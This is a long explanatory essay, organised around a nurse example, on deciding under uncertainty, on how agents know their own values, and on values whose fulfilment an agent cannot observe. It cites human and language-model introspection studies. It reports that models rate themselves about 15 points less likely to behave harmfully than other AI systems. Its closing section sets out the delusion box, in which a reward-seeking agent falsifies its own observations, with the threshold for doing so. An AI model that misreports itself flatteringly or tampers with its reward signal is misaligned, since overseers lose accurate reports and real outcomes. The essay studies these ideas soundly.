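Elliott Thornley argues that even an agent with very wide ranges of probability can rule some acts out. Suppose an infection is coming from either a river or a well, and a nurse can close only one. Closing the right one saves ten lives and closing the wrong one saves none, while treating patients instead saves four for certain. If the probability that the source is the river lies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, each closure saves between three and seven lives in expectation, so neither beats treatment across the whole range. But tossing a coin to choose between them saves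 five lives in expectation, whatever the probability. The nurse therefore knows that treatment is not best in expectation, although she can't say which closure is better.

Once the coin has landed, though, she again has to choose between one closure and treatment, and her range of probabilities doesn't determine which is better. One of the judges quoted in *Results* also objected that an act can be best at one probability in the range and terrible at another, so being best at one of them is only a weak reason to choose it.

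Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, criticised the all-or-nothing rule that one act is better only if it is better at every probability. With the ward at four lives, a range from 0.41 to 0.7 favours training outright, while one from 0.39 to 0.7 favours neither plan. Vinding suggests measuring *how much* the evidence favours one act, for instance by dividing the distance between the midpoints of the two value ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the nurse's original case, training ranges from 2 to 10 and the ward is fixed at 4, so the result is

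$$\frac{6-4}{4+0} = 0.5.$$

This measure avoids the sudden change, but it needs definite endpoints, and a judge doubted that real ranges have them.

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as unfinished thinking by an agent that already has the relevant facts, and argues that such an agent can estimate and limit how much it has missed. This account fits a nurse who has not worked out what her records imply better than one who lacks an idea she needs. Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, asks when understanding becomes too coarse to trust a best guess. DiGiovanni's answer is that this happens when comparing the options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. By that test, people can compare many everyday plans even though they are unaware of some of the consequences. It is harder to establish whether every impartial comparison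 fails the test, and Buhler thinks at least some contrived ones pass.

### Values that escape these worries

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to values that take very distant consequences into account. Honesty, compassion and a concern for near effects can still guide someone who has no idea how their acts will affect the distant future. If the nurse wants to prevent deaths around birth in her district this year, she can ignore the dictators and the council's later budgets, and Hájek's doubts about history matter little.

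Greaves notes that the problem has the same structure even for someone who cares only about their own family, since an act can affect a family in unforeseeable ways too. Most people also care about more than an act's immediate effects. Hájek points out that even moral theories built on duties or virtues usually give consequences some weight.

*Bracketing*, another proposal, keeps the wider concern but sets aside the consequences about which the agent is clueless. In the version described in the essay that shared second prize with Vinding's, the agent considers each affected person separately and leaves out those for whom it can't tell which act is better. One judge doubted that this would guide anyone in practice. Donating bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the agent would still have to weigh the two groups against each other.

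An agent with near values can still overlook options. An ambulance, which nobody has thought of, could prevent more deaths in the district this year than training would. The nurse can still put an upper limit on how much she might be missing, as she did with the figure of 40 preventable deaths. For some values, she can even know that there was no better option. If all she wanted was to keep a promise to visit a certain clinic on Tuesday, she would know after the visit that no other plan could have served that value better.

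## How well an agent knows what it values

A nurse has visited the clinic as she promised. She can be sure that no other plan would have served her values better only if she knows that keeping the promise was all she wanted. So far she has assumed that she wants above all to save lives and that she values every life equally, but she could be wrong about both.

A mistake about weights is enough to change which plan is best. Suppose that training would save six newborns a year, while an ambulance would save three mothers and one newborn. If a mother's life matters to her as much as the lives of *w* newborns, the plans are worth

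$$V(\text{training}) = 6, \qquad V(\text{ambulance}) = 1 + 3w.$$

Training is better by six to four if *w* = 1, but the ambulance is better by seven to six if *w* = 2. A nurse who believes she counts all lives equally, but in fact gives mothers twice the weight, will choose training even though the ambulance would serve her values better, however much she knows about the district.

### How anyone can know what they want

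In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne distinguishes two advantages people may have in knowing their own minds. They have *privileged access* if their beliefs about their own minds are more likely to be knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. They have *peculiar access* if they find out about their own minds in a way that works on nobody else's. Jim, for example, knows that he wants tea without watching what he does, but to find out whether his colleague Pam wants coffee, he has to ask her or see where she goes. Someone can have peculiar access without privileged access, since a man may have his own way of telling that he is anxious and still be no better at it than his friends.

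Byrne thinks people usually have both advantages with everyday desires. If Jim says he wants tea, he will generally drink it and be satisfied. But someone could sensibly question whether Jim really wants to run the company, or to stay single forever. The nurse's wish to save lives above all else is more like these ambitions than like wanting tea.

Some philosophers hold that people have direct access to their desires. John Locke compared the mind's awareness of its own operations to an internal sense, and David Armstrong proposed an inner scanner that detects mental states. Webber (2016) reads Jean-Paul Sartre as holding another version of this view, in which a certain kind of reflection makes people directly aware of what they want.

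Byrne thinks that people find out what they want by looking at the world. Gareth Evans had similarly suggested that you tell whether you believe it is raining by considering whether it is raining. For desire, Byrne first tries the rule "if an act is the best option, believe that you want to do it". This rule can't explain how someone who slightly prefers the Indian restaurant knows that he also wants to go to the sushi bar, which is not the best option. It also gives the wrong answer for someone who dislikes both restaurants and his companion, since he may judge that going to the Indian restaurant is the best option while knowing that he doesn't want to go.

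Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", in the sense of pleasant or attractive. The new rule can also go wrong. A man lying miserably on his sofa knows that a bike ride would be desirable, but he doesn't want to go. Byrne says the man avoids concluding that he wants to go because he also knows that he intends to stay where he is, that he can't do both, and that there is nothing to be said for staying on the sofa. If he wanted to go cycling, he would be on his bike. The rule needs exceptions like this one, but Byrne thinks it usually gives true answers because people tend to want what they find desirable.

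Richard Moran also thinks people learn what they want by looking outward, but he gives more weight to deliberation. On his view, a person can say what she wants because she settles the matter by considering her reasons. Webber objects that this can work for desires only if she already has some other way of knowing what she desires.

Peter Carruthers holds that people learn about their own states through the same kind of inference they use to learn about other people's (described in Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026, *Can LLMs Introspect?*). On this view, the nurse would infer from what she does, what moves her and what she catches herself thinking that she cares about mothers. She may know herself better than a colleague knows her, but only because she has more evidence.

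Byrne argues against mixing these accounts. If people used reasoning to learn what they believe but a scanner to detect their sensations, the scanner could fail while the reasoning still worked. Someone with this fault would know her own opinions but could tell that her shin itched only by noticing that she was scratching it. Nobody seems to have this condition. The argument favours a single method for knowing all of one's mental states, which could be either Byrne's or Carruthers's.

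Experiments can help decide between these views. If Carruthers is right, a stranger who has seen all the relevant evidence should be able to describe a person's preferences about as well as that person can. On the other views, the person should do better. Byrne's rule leaves part of the nurse's question open. She could use it to learn that she wants to save both mothers and newborns, but Byrne deliberately sets aside how people know which of two things they want *more*.

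### A preference that slowly fades

Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that nobody can always know their own states of mind, however carefully they reflect. He called a condition *luminous* if, whenever it holds, the person it concerns is in a position to know that it holds. He argued that feeling cold is not luminous, and the same argument applies to having a preference.

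On 1 January the nurse clearly wants to train clinic staff more than she wants to work on the ward. By 31 December she clearly wants the ward more. Her preference has changed by the same tiny amount each day, and every day she has asked herself which she wants more. The argument has four premises:

1. On the first day, she wants training more.
2. If she wants training more on any day, she knows on that day that she does. (This is luminosity.)
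3. If she knows on any day that she wants training more, she still wants it more on the next day. (This is the margin for error.)
4. On the last day, she does not want training more.

The first two premises imply that she knows on the first day that she wants training more. The third implies that she still wants it more on the second day. She knows that too, by luminosity, and the same reasoning applies to each later day of the year. So she would still want training more on 31 December, which contradicts the fourth premise. Smithies makes the general point that luminosity and a margin for error together imply that a small step can never take someone out of the condition.

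The first and last premises describe the case, so one of the middle two must be false. Williamson rejects luminosity because he thinks knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose day 200 is the last day on which the nurse wants training more. On day 201 she feels almost the same, so she is almost as confident that she wants training more, but she is wrong. Her belief on day 200 was true, but it was too lucky to be knowledge, because it would have been false in a situation she could hardly tell apart from her own.

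If this is correct, on some days, perhaps only a few, she wants training more and cannot know it. If she can judge the strength of her preference only to within ten days' worth of change, these are roughly the last ten days before the preference disappears. By then it has fallen to about a twentieth of its original strength, so a wrong choice would matter little by her own values. The argument gives her no reason to doubt much stronger preferences, such as preferring to save a life over having a free afternoon.

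Most critics attack the margin for error. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) argues that it holds only if a condition and a person's beliefs about it can be "radically disjoint" even after ideal reflection. A defender of luminosity would deny that they can be. Perhaps part of wanting training more is being disposed to judge, on reflection, that one wants it more. Then on day 201, when the nurse no longer wanted training more, she would no longer believe that she did, so her belief on day 200 would not have come close to being false.

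According to *Are We Luminous?*, which defends Williamson, critics also complain that the premise gets its appeal from the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them does. Similarly, it may seem that one day could never make the difference between wanting training more and not wanting it more. The nurse's case can avoid this problem if her preference has an exact strength and any strength above zero counts as wanting training more. There is then a definite last day on which she wants it more, and the margin for error has to depend on how finely she can distinguish strengths. But this doesn't answer Berker, because a belief that partly constitutes the preference could still end on exactly the day the preference does.

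Nobody can test what ideal reflection would achieve, but psychologists have tested whether beliefs about preferences come apart from the preferences under ordinary reflection.

### Good reasons for the wrong choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 people in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the pair they thought was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

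Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by considering what would plausibly have caused them, which is close to Carruthers's view. If the true cause is obvious, the explanation will be right, but a stranger could have given the same one. The stockings experiment shows that people can be unaware of a cause of their choice. It shows less about whether they know their values, because the shoppers presumably did value good quality and were only wrong about why one pair seemed better.

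Herbert Simon and his colleague K. Anders Ericsson held that people can report their thoughts reliably while they are having them, even if they are bad at explaining afterwards why they acted. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarised debate about introspection. In a later review, *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn attribute most failures of self-knowledge to much of the mind being inaccessible to consciousness, and think that repression of unwelcome thoughts is a less common cause. If they are right, a nurse who simply looks inward with more courage may not learn much more.

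In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and handed over the chosen photograph so that the participant could explain the choice. In some trials, the researchers used a conjuror's trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants detected only about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected, and some cited features that only that face had.

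According to the British Psychological Society's research digest, these explanations did not differ from explanations of real choices in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Petter Johansson told the digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swaps but were afraid to mention them. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, ran a similar experiment with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked the shoppers to sample their choice again while explaining it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* notes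 that many people in such experiments miss the change even when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

A person who fails to notice a swap might still know what she values, since she may have had only a slight preference or forgotten which jam she picked. But if she can give equally good reasons for the jam she rejected, her reasons are poor evidence of why she chose the other. The nurse should be similarly careful about an eloquent defence of training, because she might have defended the ward just as well if someone had convinced her that she had chosen it. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, a follow-up by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), also found that people who accept the wrong face may go on to prefer it.

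### Where people know their own weights

A better test for the nurse's purposes is to ask people how much weight they give each feature of their options, then compare their answers with the weights that explain their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues did this in five studies with a total of 1,144 Americans (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, 2025). In two studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described in a table by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, participants chose between real films and later had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

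Afterwards, the participants rated how much each feature had mattered to them, without having known they would be asked. The researchers found the set of weights that best predicted each person's choices and calculated its correlation with the weights that person reported. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films.

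About half the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which made it easy for them to report accurately. Excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues think earlier studies underestimated the accuracy of people's reports by assuming that everyone weighs all the features and adds them up. Only 40% of their participants did so, while the others used shortcuts, such as giving equal weight to every feature they cared about.

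Strangers did less well. The researchers showed each stranger all of one participant's choices and paid the strangers according to how accurately they worked out the weights.

| Choices | Average correlation for the people who chose | Average correlation for strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

This is hard to explain if people know their preferences only by observing what they choose. Carruthers could reply that the participants had other evidence, such as what they were thinking while they compared the homes. They might also have formed theories about themselves from past choices, but then people with more experience choosing homes or films should have done better, and they didn't.

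The result surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average guess was 0.44. The highest guess was 0.80, made by three of them.

People were worse at reporting how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which of three shortcuts they had or hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the researchers' measures predicted who would do well, including questionnaires about how much insight people believed they had. So the nurse can't rely much on her feeling that she knows her own mind.

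The favourable results come from conditions that made self-knowledge easier. Participants saw the features in a nine-row table and had instructions to pay attention to how they chose. In the stockings study, nobody had listed "furthest to the right" as a feature, and nobody has listed the features of the nurse's career either. Morris and colleagues accept that people may know less about influences that are harder to see, and that in choices involving other people they may prefer not to know about their own biases.

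She could still use the method on herself. If she repeatedly chooses programmes that save two mothers over programmes that save three newborns, but chooses saving four newborns over saving two mothers, her choices imply that *w* is between 1.5 and 2. Training is still better at *w* = 1.5, by 6 to 5.5, but the plans are equal at *w* = 5/3, so she would need to make further choices to find out which plan her weights favour.

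Even then, she would know what influenced her choices, which may not be what she values. A manager might discover that he has been giving weight to applicants' accents, and be ashamed of it. Morris and colleagues tested whether people know the weights behind their choices, not whether they endorse those weights. If the nurse's choices imply that *w* is 2 while she sincerely thinks that all lives count equally, she may be wrong about her values, or she may have failed to act on them.

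### Preferences planted in language models

Researchers can only estimate how much weight a person gives to different considerations, but they can train a language model to have a preference and then check whether it reports that preference correctly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of consistent behaviour, such as risk-seeking, without describing the behaviour. When asked, the models could describe their new tendency with some accuracy. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), a paper on training models to report what they have learned, describes this ability as unreliable without such training.

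Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted something more exact. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. For every character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the options. The character always preferred the option with the higher value of

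$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,x_i,$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of feature *i* and *x<sub>i</sub>* measures how much of it the option has, on a common scale. Suppose that Macbeth's weights are 80 for floor area and −60 for ceiling height, and that two flats differ only in these. One scores 0.9 for area and 0.5 for height, which gives 72 − 30 = 42. The other scores 0.6 and 0.2, which gives 48 − 12 = 36, so Macbeth takes the first.

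The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training data did not include the weights. They then asked the models to make new choices for the characters and, in separate conversations, to report the weights they were using. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

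Common sense couldn't have produced this match, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Versions of the models without the training reported weights that had almost no correlation with the planted ones. The trained models also couldn't have inferred the weights from choices, as the stranger in the study of homes had to, because the conversations in which they reported the weights contained no choices.

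Reporting also improved with practice. The researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to about 0.75, close to what Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The practice even helped with characters whose preferences nobody had planted. When GPT-4o chose for them based on its own idea of what they would like, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

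### Accurate reports without introspection

The nurse might report correctly that she wants above all to save lives, but only because that is what nurses are supposed to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it was trained to say so, without inspecting how it is built. To count as introspection, a report must also depend on the state it describes. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models meet this condition. Training on Macbeth's choices might have separately taught the models to choose by certain weights and to report those weights.

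Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public, to find out. They repeated the experiment at different points in the model's training. The first column below compares the model's choices with the planted preferences, and the second compares its reports with its choices.

| Training steps | Choices match planted preferences | Reports match choices |
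|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model chose well for the characters but couldn't describe how it was choosing. After 3,000 steps it could, although nobody had trained it to report anything. So an agent can act consistently on a preference well before it can describe the preference.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues removed what the model had learned, a few layers at a time, and found that the version with accurate reports stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the other version. They suggest that the part of the model that puts information into words can only use what reaches it in time. A test on a smaller model supports this. It never learned to report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports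 were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

They then asked whether choosing and reporting draw on the same stored information. They made 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one gave accurate reports. They estimated how much each part of what a model had learned contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

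This is good evidence that the accurate reports, as a group, share a cause with the choices they describe. It can't establish this for any single model, because the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues point out that a model with accurate reports and low similarity might be right for the wrong reasons. The preferences were also very simple, combining five features by addition.

Singh and colleagues set a higher standard for introspection, which in their strict sense requires a system to represent its own states as such, not merely be affected by them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large may always be right, but it doesn't introspect in this sense. They also show that a test of introspection can mislead. In an earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity.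 They found that a simple statistical method given only the input sentences could predict the labels at least as well, so the models might have made their predictions without introspecting.

Some self-knowledge may not require introspection. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models could learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. Singh and colleagues note that such a model may simply be working out what it would do and reporting the result. The nurse can do the same by imagining a choice between two programmes and seeing which one she picks, but this doesn't tell her why she picks it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether models have any privileged access to their own states.

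### Preferences that nobody planted

Without such training, models do much worse at describing themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models, some of them versions of the same one, to predict their own behaviour on nine tests. In one test, a user disputes the model's correct answers in various academic subjects, and the model has to predict how often it will give in on each subject. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour across the tests.

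| How the prediction was made | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model predicts its own behaviour from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model also sees the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model sees the questions and predicts what AI systems in general would do | 0.28 |
| Other models see the questions and predict their own behaviour | 0.35 |

In the study of homes, people described themselves more accurately than strangers described them. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own description did. Each model's predictions also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as they matched its own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were describing AI assistants in general. If so, the models were relying on a theory of how AI systems behave, much as Nisbett and Wilson argued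 that people rely on a theory of human behaviour when they report on themselves. The three most advanced models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, though the data can't rule out a small one.

The models' predictions about themselves were also biased in their favour. For harmful behaviours, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI systems in general. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before the training.

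In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tested whether a model's description of itself contains enough to reproduce its preferences. Ten models each made 110 choices, such as between an exact figure and a memorable rounded one for a headline, and wrote descriptions of themselves. Other models then read a description and faced the same choices. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, a model that repeats the test scores 0.979 against its earlier answers, and two unrelated models score about 0.89 against each other. Reading a model's description of itself brought other models no closer to its choices on average, while reading a list of its actual answers raised their score to about 0.96.

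The readers could follow a description that contained enough detail. When the researchers gave a model a set of preferences to adopt, the description it then wrote of itself raised the readers' scores by 0.185, almost as much as the 0.198 they gained from the original instructions. But the model had those instructions in front of it as it wrote, so we can't tell from this comparison why the ordinary descriptions failed.

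Babu and colleagues stress that a true description can still fail this test. A model may truthfully write that it values accuracy and still leave open whether it would round the figure in a headline. Likewise, the nurse's "above all to save lives" may be true, but it doesn't tell her what *w* is. Reading its own description can even make a model's choices less consistent. When the models read their own descriptions and made the choices again, their average match with their earlier choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918, a slightly larger drop than when they read unrelated prose of about the same length.

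## Values whose fulfilment the agent cannot observe

A nurse who knows exactly what she values might still be unable to tell whether she is getting it. She wants the clinic staff she trains to save mothers' lives, but she moves on and never meets most of the mothers who live because of her work. She also wants her friend's praise for that work to be sincere, but she cannot tell sincere praise from well-acted praise. Both values concern facts that she can judge only from her own experiences.

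### Wanting something to be so

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they choose. They float in a tank without knowing it, feeling that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, partly because someone who longs to write a novel wants to write it, not just feel as if they had. In a later passage he describes a man whose critics only pretend to admire his work, whose partner is secretly unfaithful and whose children detest him. The man never finds out and enjoys his life. But he enjoys the admiration and love because he thinks they are real, and "he wants them to be so".

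In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports that 66 of 79 students given Nozick's scenario chose reality. Some of them may have done so because they preferred the life they already had. In an early version of a scenario meant to remove that bias, Weijers asked students whether a stranger should connect to the machine, and 75 of 124 thought he should. Weijers concludes that the less biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the theory that only experiences matter to how well a life goes.

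Whether a person's values are fulfilled is a different question from how well that person's life goes. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, discusses Derek Parfit's example of a traveller who meets a sick stranger on a train and comes to want the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers. The traveller's desire is fulfilled, but many philosophers doubt that this makes the traveller's life better. Barrett's explanation is that the traveller wanted the recovery for the stranger's sake. According to a rival account, *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, a fulfilled desire benefits people only if they are aware of its fulfilment.

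The nurse can accept either account, because she wants mothers to survive for their own sake. She would face the same difficulty if she thought only experiences had value, since she can't observe other people's experiences either.

### Values that depend on a model of the world

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this difficulty affects nearly everything people value. People care about trees, friends and strangers' happiness, but their eyes and ears receive only light and sound. They infer the rest using a model of the world. Statisticians call something that a model infers rather than observes a *latent variable*. If *Z* stands for the latent variables a person cares about and *X* for everything the person observes, then the person wants *U(Z)* to be high but can calculate only the estimate

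$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(Z)\mid X\,].$$

Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never learn whether this is true. Even seeing the person smile, however often, might not settle the question, because a smile can look the same whether or not the person is happy.

Raising the estimate can be very different from raising *U(Z)*. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person ranks a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that the person wants to keep genocides out of the news.

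If a person's model of the world is wrong, the thing they value may not exist. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts. A helper who uses this person's model will make bad predictions, but a helper with a better model may find nothing in it that corresponds to a ghost. An agent that improves its own model may likewise find nothing in it that corresponds to what it values.

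De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to carry values over to a new model. For each state *s* in the new model, a map *φ* gives the probability that it corresponds to each state *o* in the old one. The agent then values the new state at

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_o \varphi(o \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o).$$

Suppose the nurse used to classify mothers as either "well", worth 1, or "ill", worth 0. She then learns that some mothers carry an infection without symptoms. If the map assigns such a mother to "well" with probability 0.9, her state is worth 0.9. De Blanc chooses the map partly so that the two models make similar predictions about what the agent will observe. An infection without symptoms looks like health, so the map may give it nearly the same value, even if the nurse would consider it an illness once she understood it.

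Some latent variables are certain to survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them differently. One agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of the other's, whatever model the other uses, exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Once the agent knows the variable, neither set of observations tells it anything more about the other.
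2. Either set is enough by itself to determine the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium very nearly meets both conditions for two distant parts of the gas. Any model that explains why the two parts are related has to contain the information they share, which includes the temperature. The second condition is necessary because the other agent could use either set of observations as its own latent variable.

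The nurse's concern about whether deaths are common in her district should therefore carry over to a new model, since either of two large batches of accurate records would be enough to find the answer. There may be no such evidence of whether her friend meant one particular compliment, so she has no guarantee that a new model would preserve the distinction between the friend meaning it and not meaning it.

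### Two worlds that look the same

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent usually sees each reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents that don't, such as a donor in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa and never sees the result.

Kosoy shows that learning can be impossible even if the agent never does anything irreversible. Suppose a donor chooses between two funds every month. One saves a life with each donation and the other does nothing. Both send the same thank-you letter, and nothing else the donor could ever observe depends on which fund works.

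Let *K* be the number of months out of *n* in which she chooses fund A. She sees the same letters whichever fund works, so the average value of *K* is also the same. Her expected regret, in lives, is

$$R_A = n - \mathbb{E}[K] \quad\text{if A works}, \qquad R_B = \mathbb{E}[K] \quad\text{if B works}.$$

The average losses in the two cases add up to *n*, so at least one is *n*/2 or more. Over ten years, any way of choosing therefore loses an average of at least 60 lives in one of the cases. If the letters truthfully reported whether each donation had saved a life, she could choose correctly after the first month and would lose at most one life.

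The donor can still do what is best in expectation. If she starts out 70% sure that A works, she should always choose A, and after ten years she will still be 70% sure. Unlike the agents who settled on the worse option after a run of bad luck, she could not have learned more by experimenting longer.

She could also make her regret seem to disappear by changing how she measures it. If she thinks the funds are equally likely to work, each donation saves half a life in expectation. If she treats this estimate as her reward and compares herself with someone who uses the same estimate, both score 0.5 a month, so her regret appears to be zero. But on average she saves half a life less each month than someone who knows which fund works. Kosoy therefore measures regret using the true reward, even though the agent never sees it.

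### When the agent can learn again

Kosoy distinguishes rewards that an agent merely doesn't perceive from rewards that no experiment could reveal. The malaria donor's reward is of the first kind, because someone could check how people in Africa are doing. To exclude the second kind, Kosoy defines states by what the agent could observe after each possible series of actions, so states that no experiment can tell apart count as one state and have the same reward. The reward must also vary continuously, and a lottery between states must be worth the probability-weighted average of their rewards.

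Kosoy proves that for every reward of this kind there is an experiment that gives the right value on average, though any single result may be far off. Running the experiment can destroy what the agent values. In one example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips uses levers to shape metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see whether it has made any, but opening the shutter ruins them. It therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from the few times it looked.

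Being able to run such an experiment isn't enough to guarantee that the agent will do well. Kosoy proves a limit on regret for an agent that alternates between acting and running the experiment, under these further conditions:

- The experiment takes a limited time on average.
- The agent cannot make mistakes that permanently reduce what it can achieve.
- The agent gives later periods nearly as much weight as earlier ones.
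- The agent can see which state it is in, though it may not know what that state is worth. A robot sorting balls by weight, for example, may be able to tell gold from silver without knowing which is heavier.

Dying usually violates the second condition. A bodyguard robot may have good reason to block a bullet, but if the bullet destroys it, it can't check whether the person survived. Similarly, a nurse who wants her clinics to thrive after her death can't check whether they do.

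A related theory, *partial monitoring*, shows how much it matters what an agent must give up to get information. The agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees some feedback, which may not include its payoff. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, prove that every such game with finitely many actions and outcomes falls into one of four classes. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes these classes in plain words. For each class, the table shows how the smallest regret an agent can guarantee grows over *n* rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

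| Class | Price of useful information | Regret | With a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None needed | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Small | √*n* | 1,000 |
| Hard | Heavy | *n*<sup>2/3</sup> | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not available at any price | *n* | 1,000,000 |

The donor with identical letters is playing a hopeless game. Suppose she could commission audits, each costing one month's donation. After *m* audits, her estimate of the difference between the funds is off by about 1/√*m*, so she may lose that much in each of about *n* months. The total loss, *m* + *n*/√*m*, is smallest when *m* is roughly *n*<sup>2/3</sup>. The loss is then also of order *n*<sup>2/3</sup>, which makes this a hard game.

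Once an agent has learned enough, it may do best to stop observing its rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can press a button to see its rewards, but is penalized while the display is on. It must first press the button to find out where the reward is. After that, its best policy is to leave the display off and collect the reward without seeing it.

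In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study what an agent should do when some rewards stay hidden forever. In their example, the agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold, or left to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. It can never see what happens when it goes left. Their algorithm assumes the worst about any reward it still hasn't seen after enough attempts, so it takes the gold. This is the best policy in the worst world consistent with what the agent can observe, but the agent may be missing the treasure. They also assume that whatever shows the agent its rewards reveals either the real reward or nothing.

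### The delusion box

An agent may be able to falsify its own observations. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a *delusion box* that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program *d*. If the world sends the observation *o*, the agent receives *d(o)*. The program can pass *o* through unchanged or replace it with any observation the agent chooses.

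Suppose the agent's observations include a reward between 0 and 1, and it wants this number to be as high as possible. Let *P* be its probability that it has such a box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. By programming the box to show a reward of 1, it can expect at least *P* per step. Without using the box, it can expect at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). So it will use the box once

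$$P > Pr + (1-P), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If *r* is 0.5, being two thirds sure that the box exists is enough for the agent to use it. The agent makes no mistake by its own standard, because it wanted a high number and gets one. Ring and Orseau argue less formally that agents seeking correct predictions, or a goal defined by what they observe, would also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use it, because made-up observations teach it little about the world.

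Suppose a nurse judges herself only by the number of deaths recorded in a clinic's register. If she could tell the clerk what to write, she would have a delusion box, and leaving out a death would improve her score as much as preventing one.

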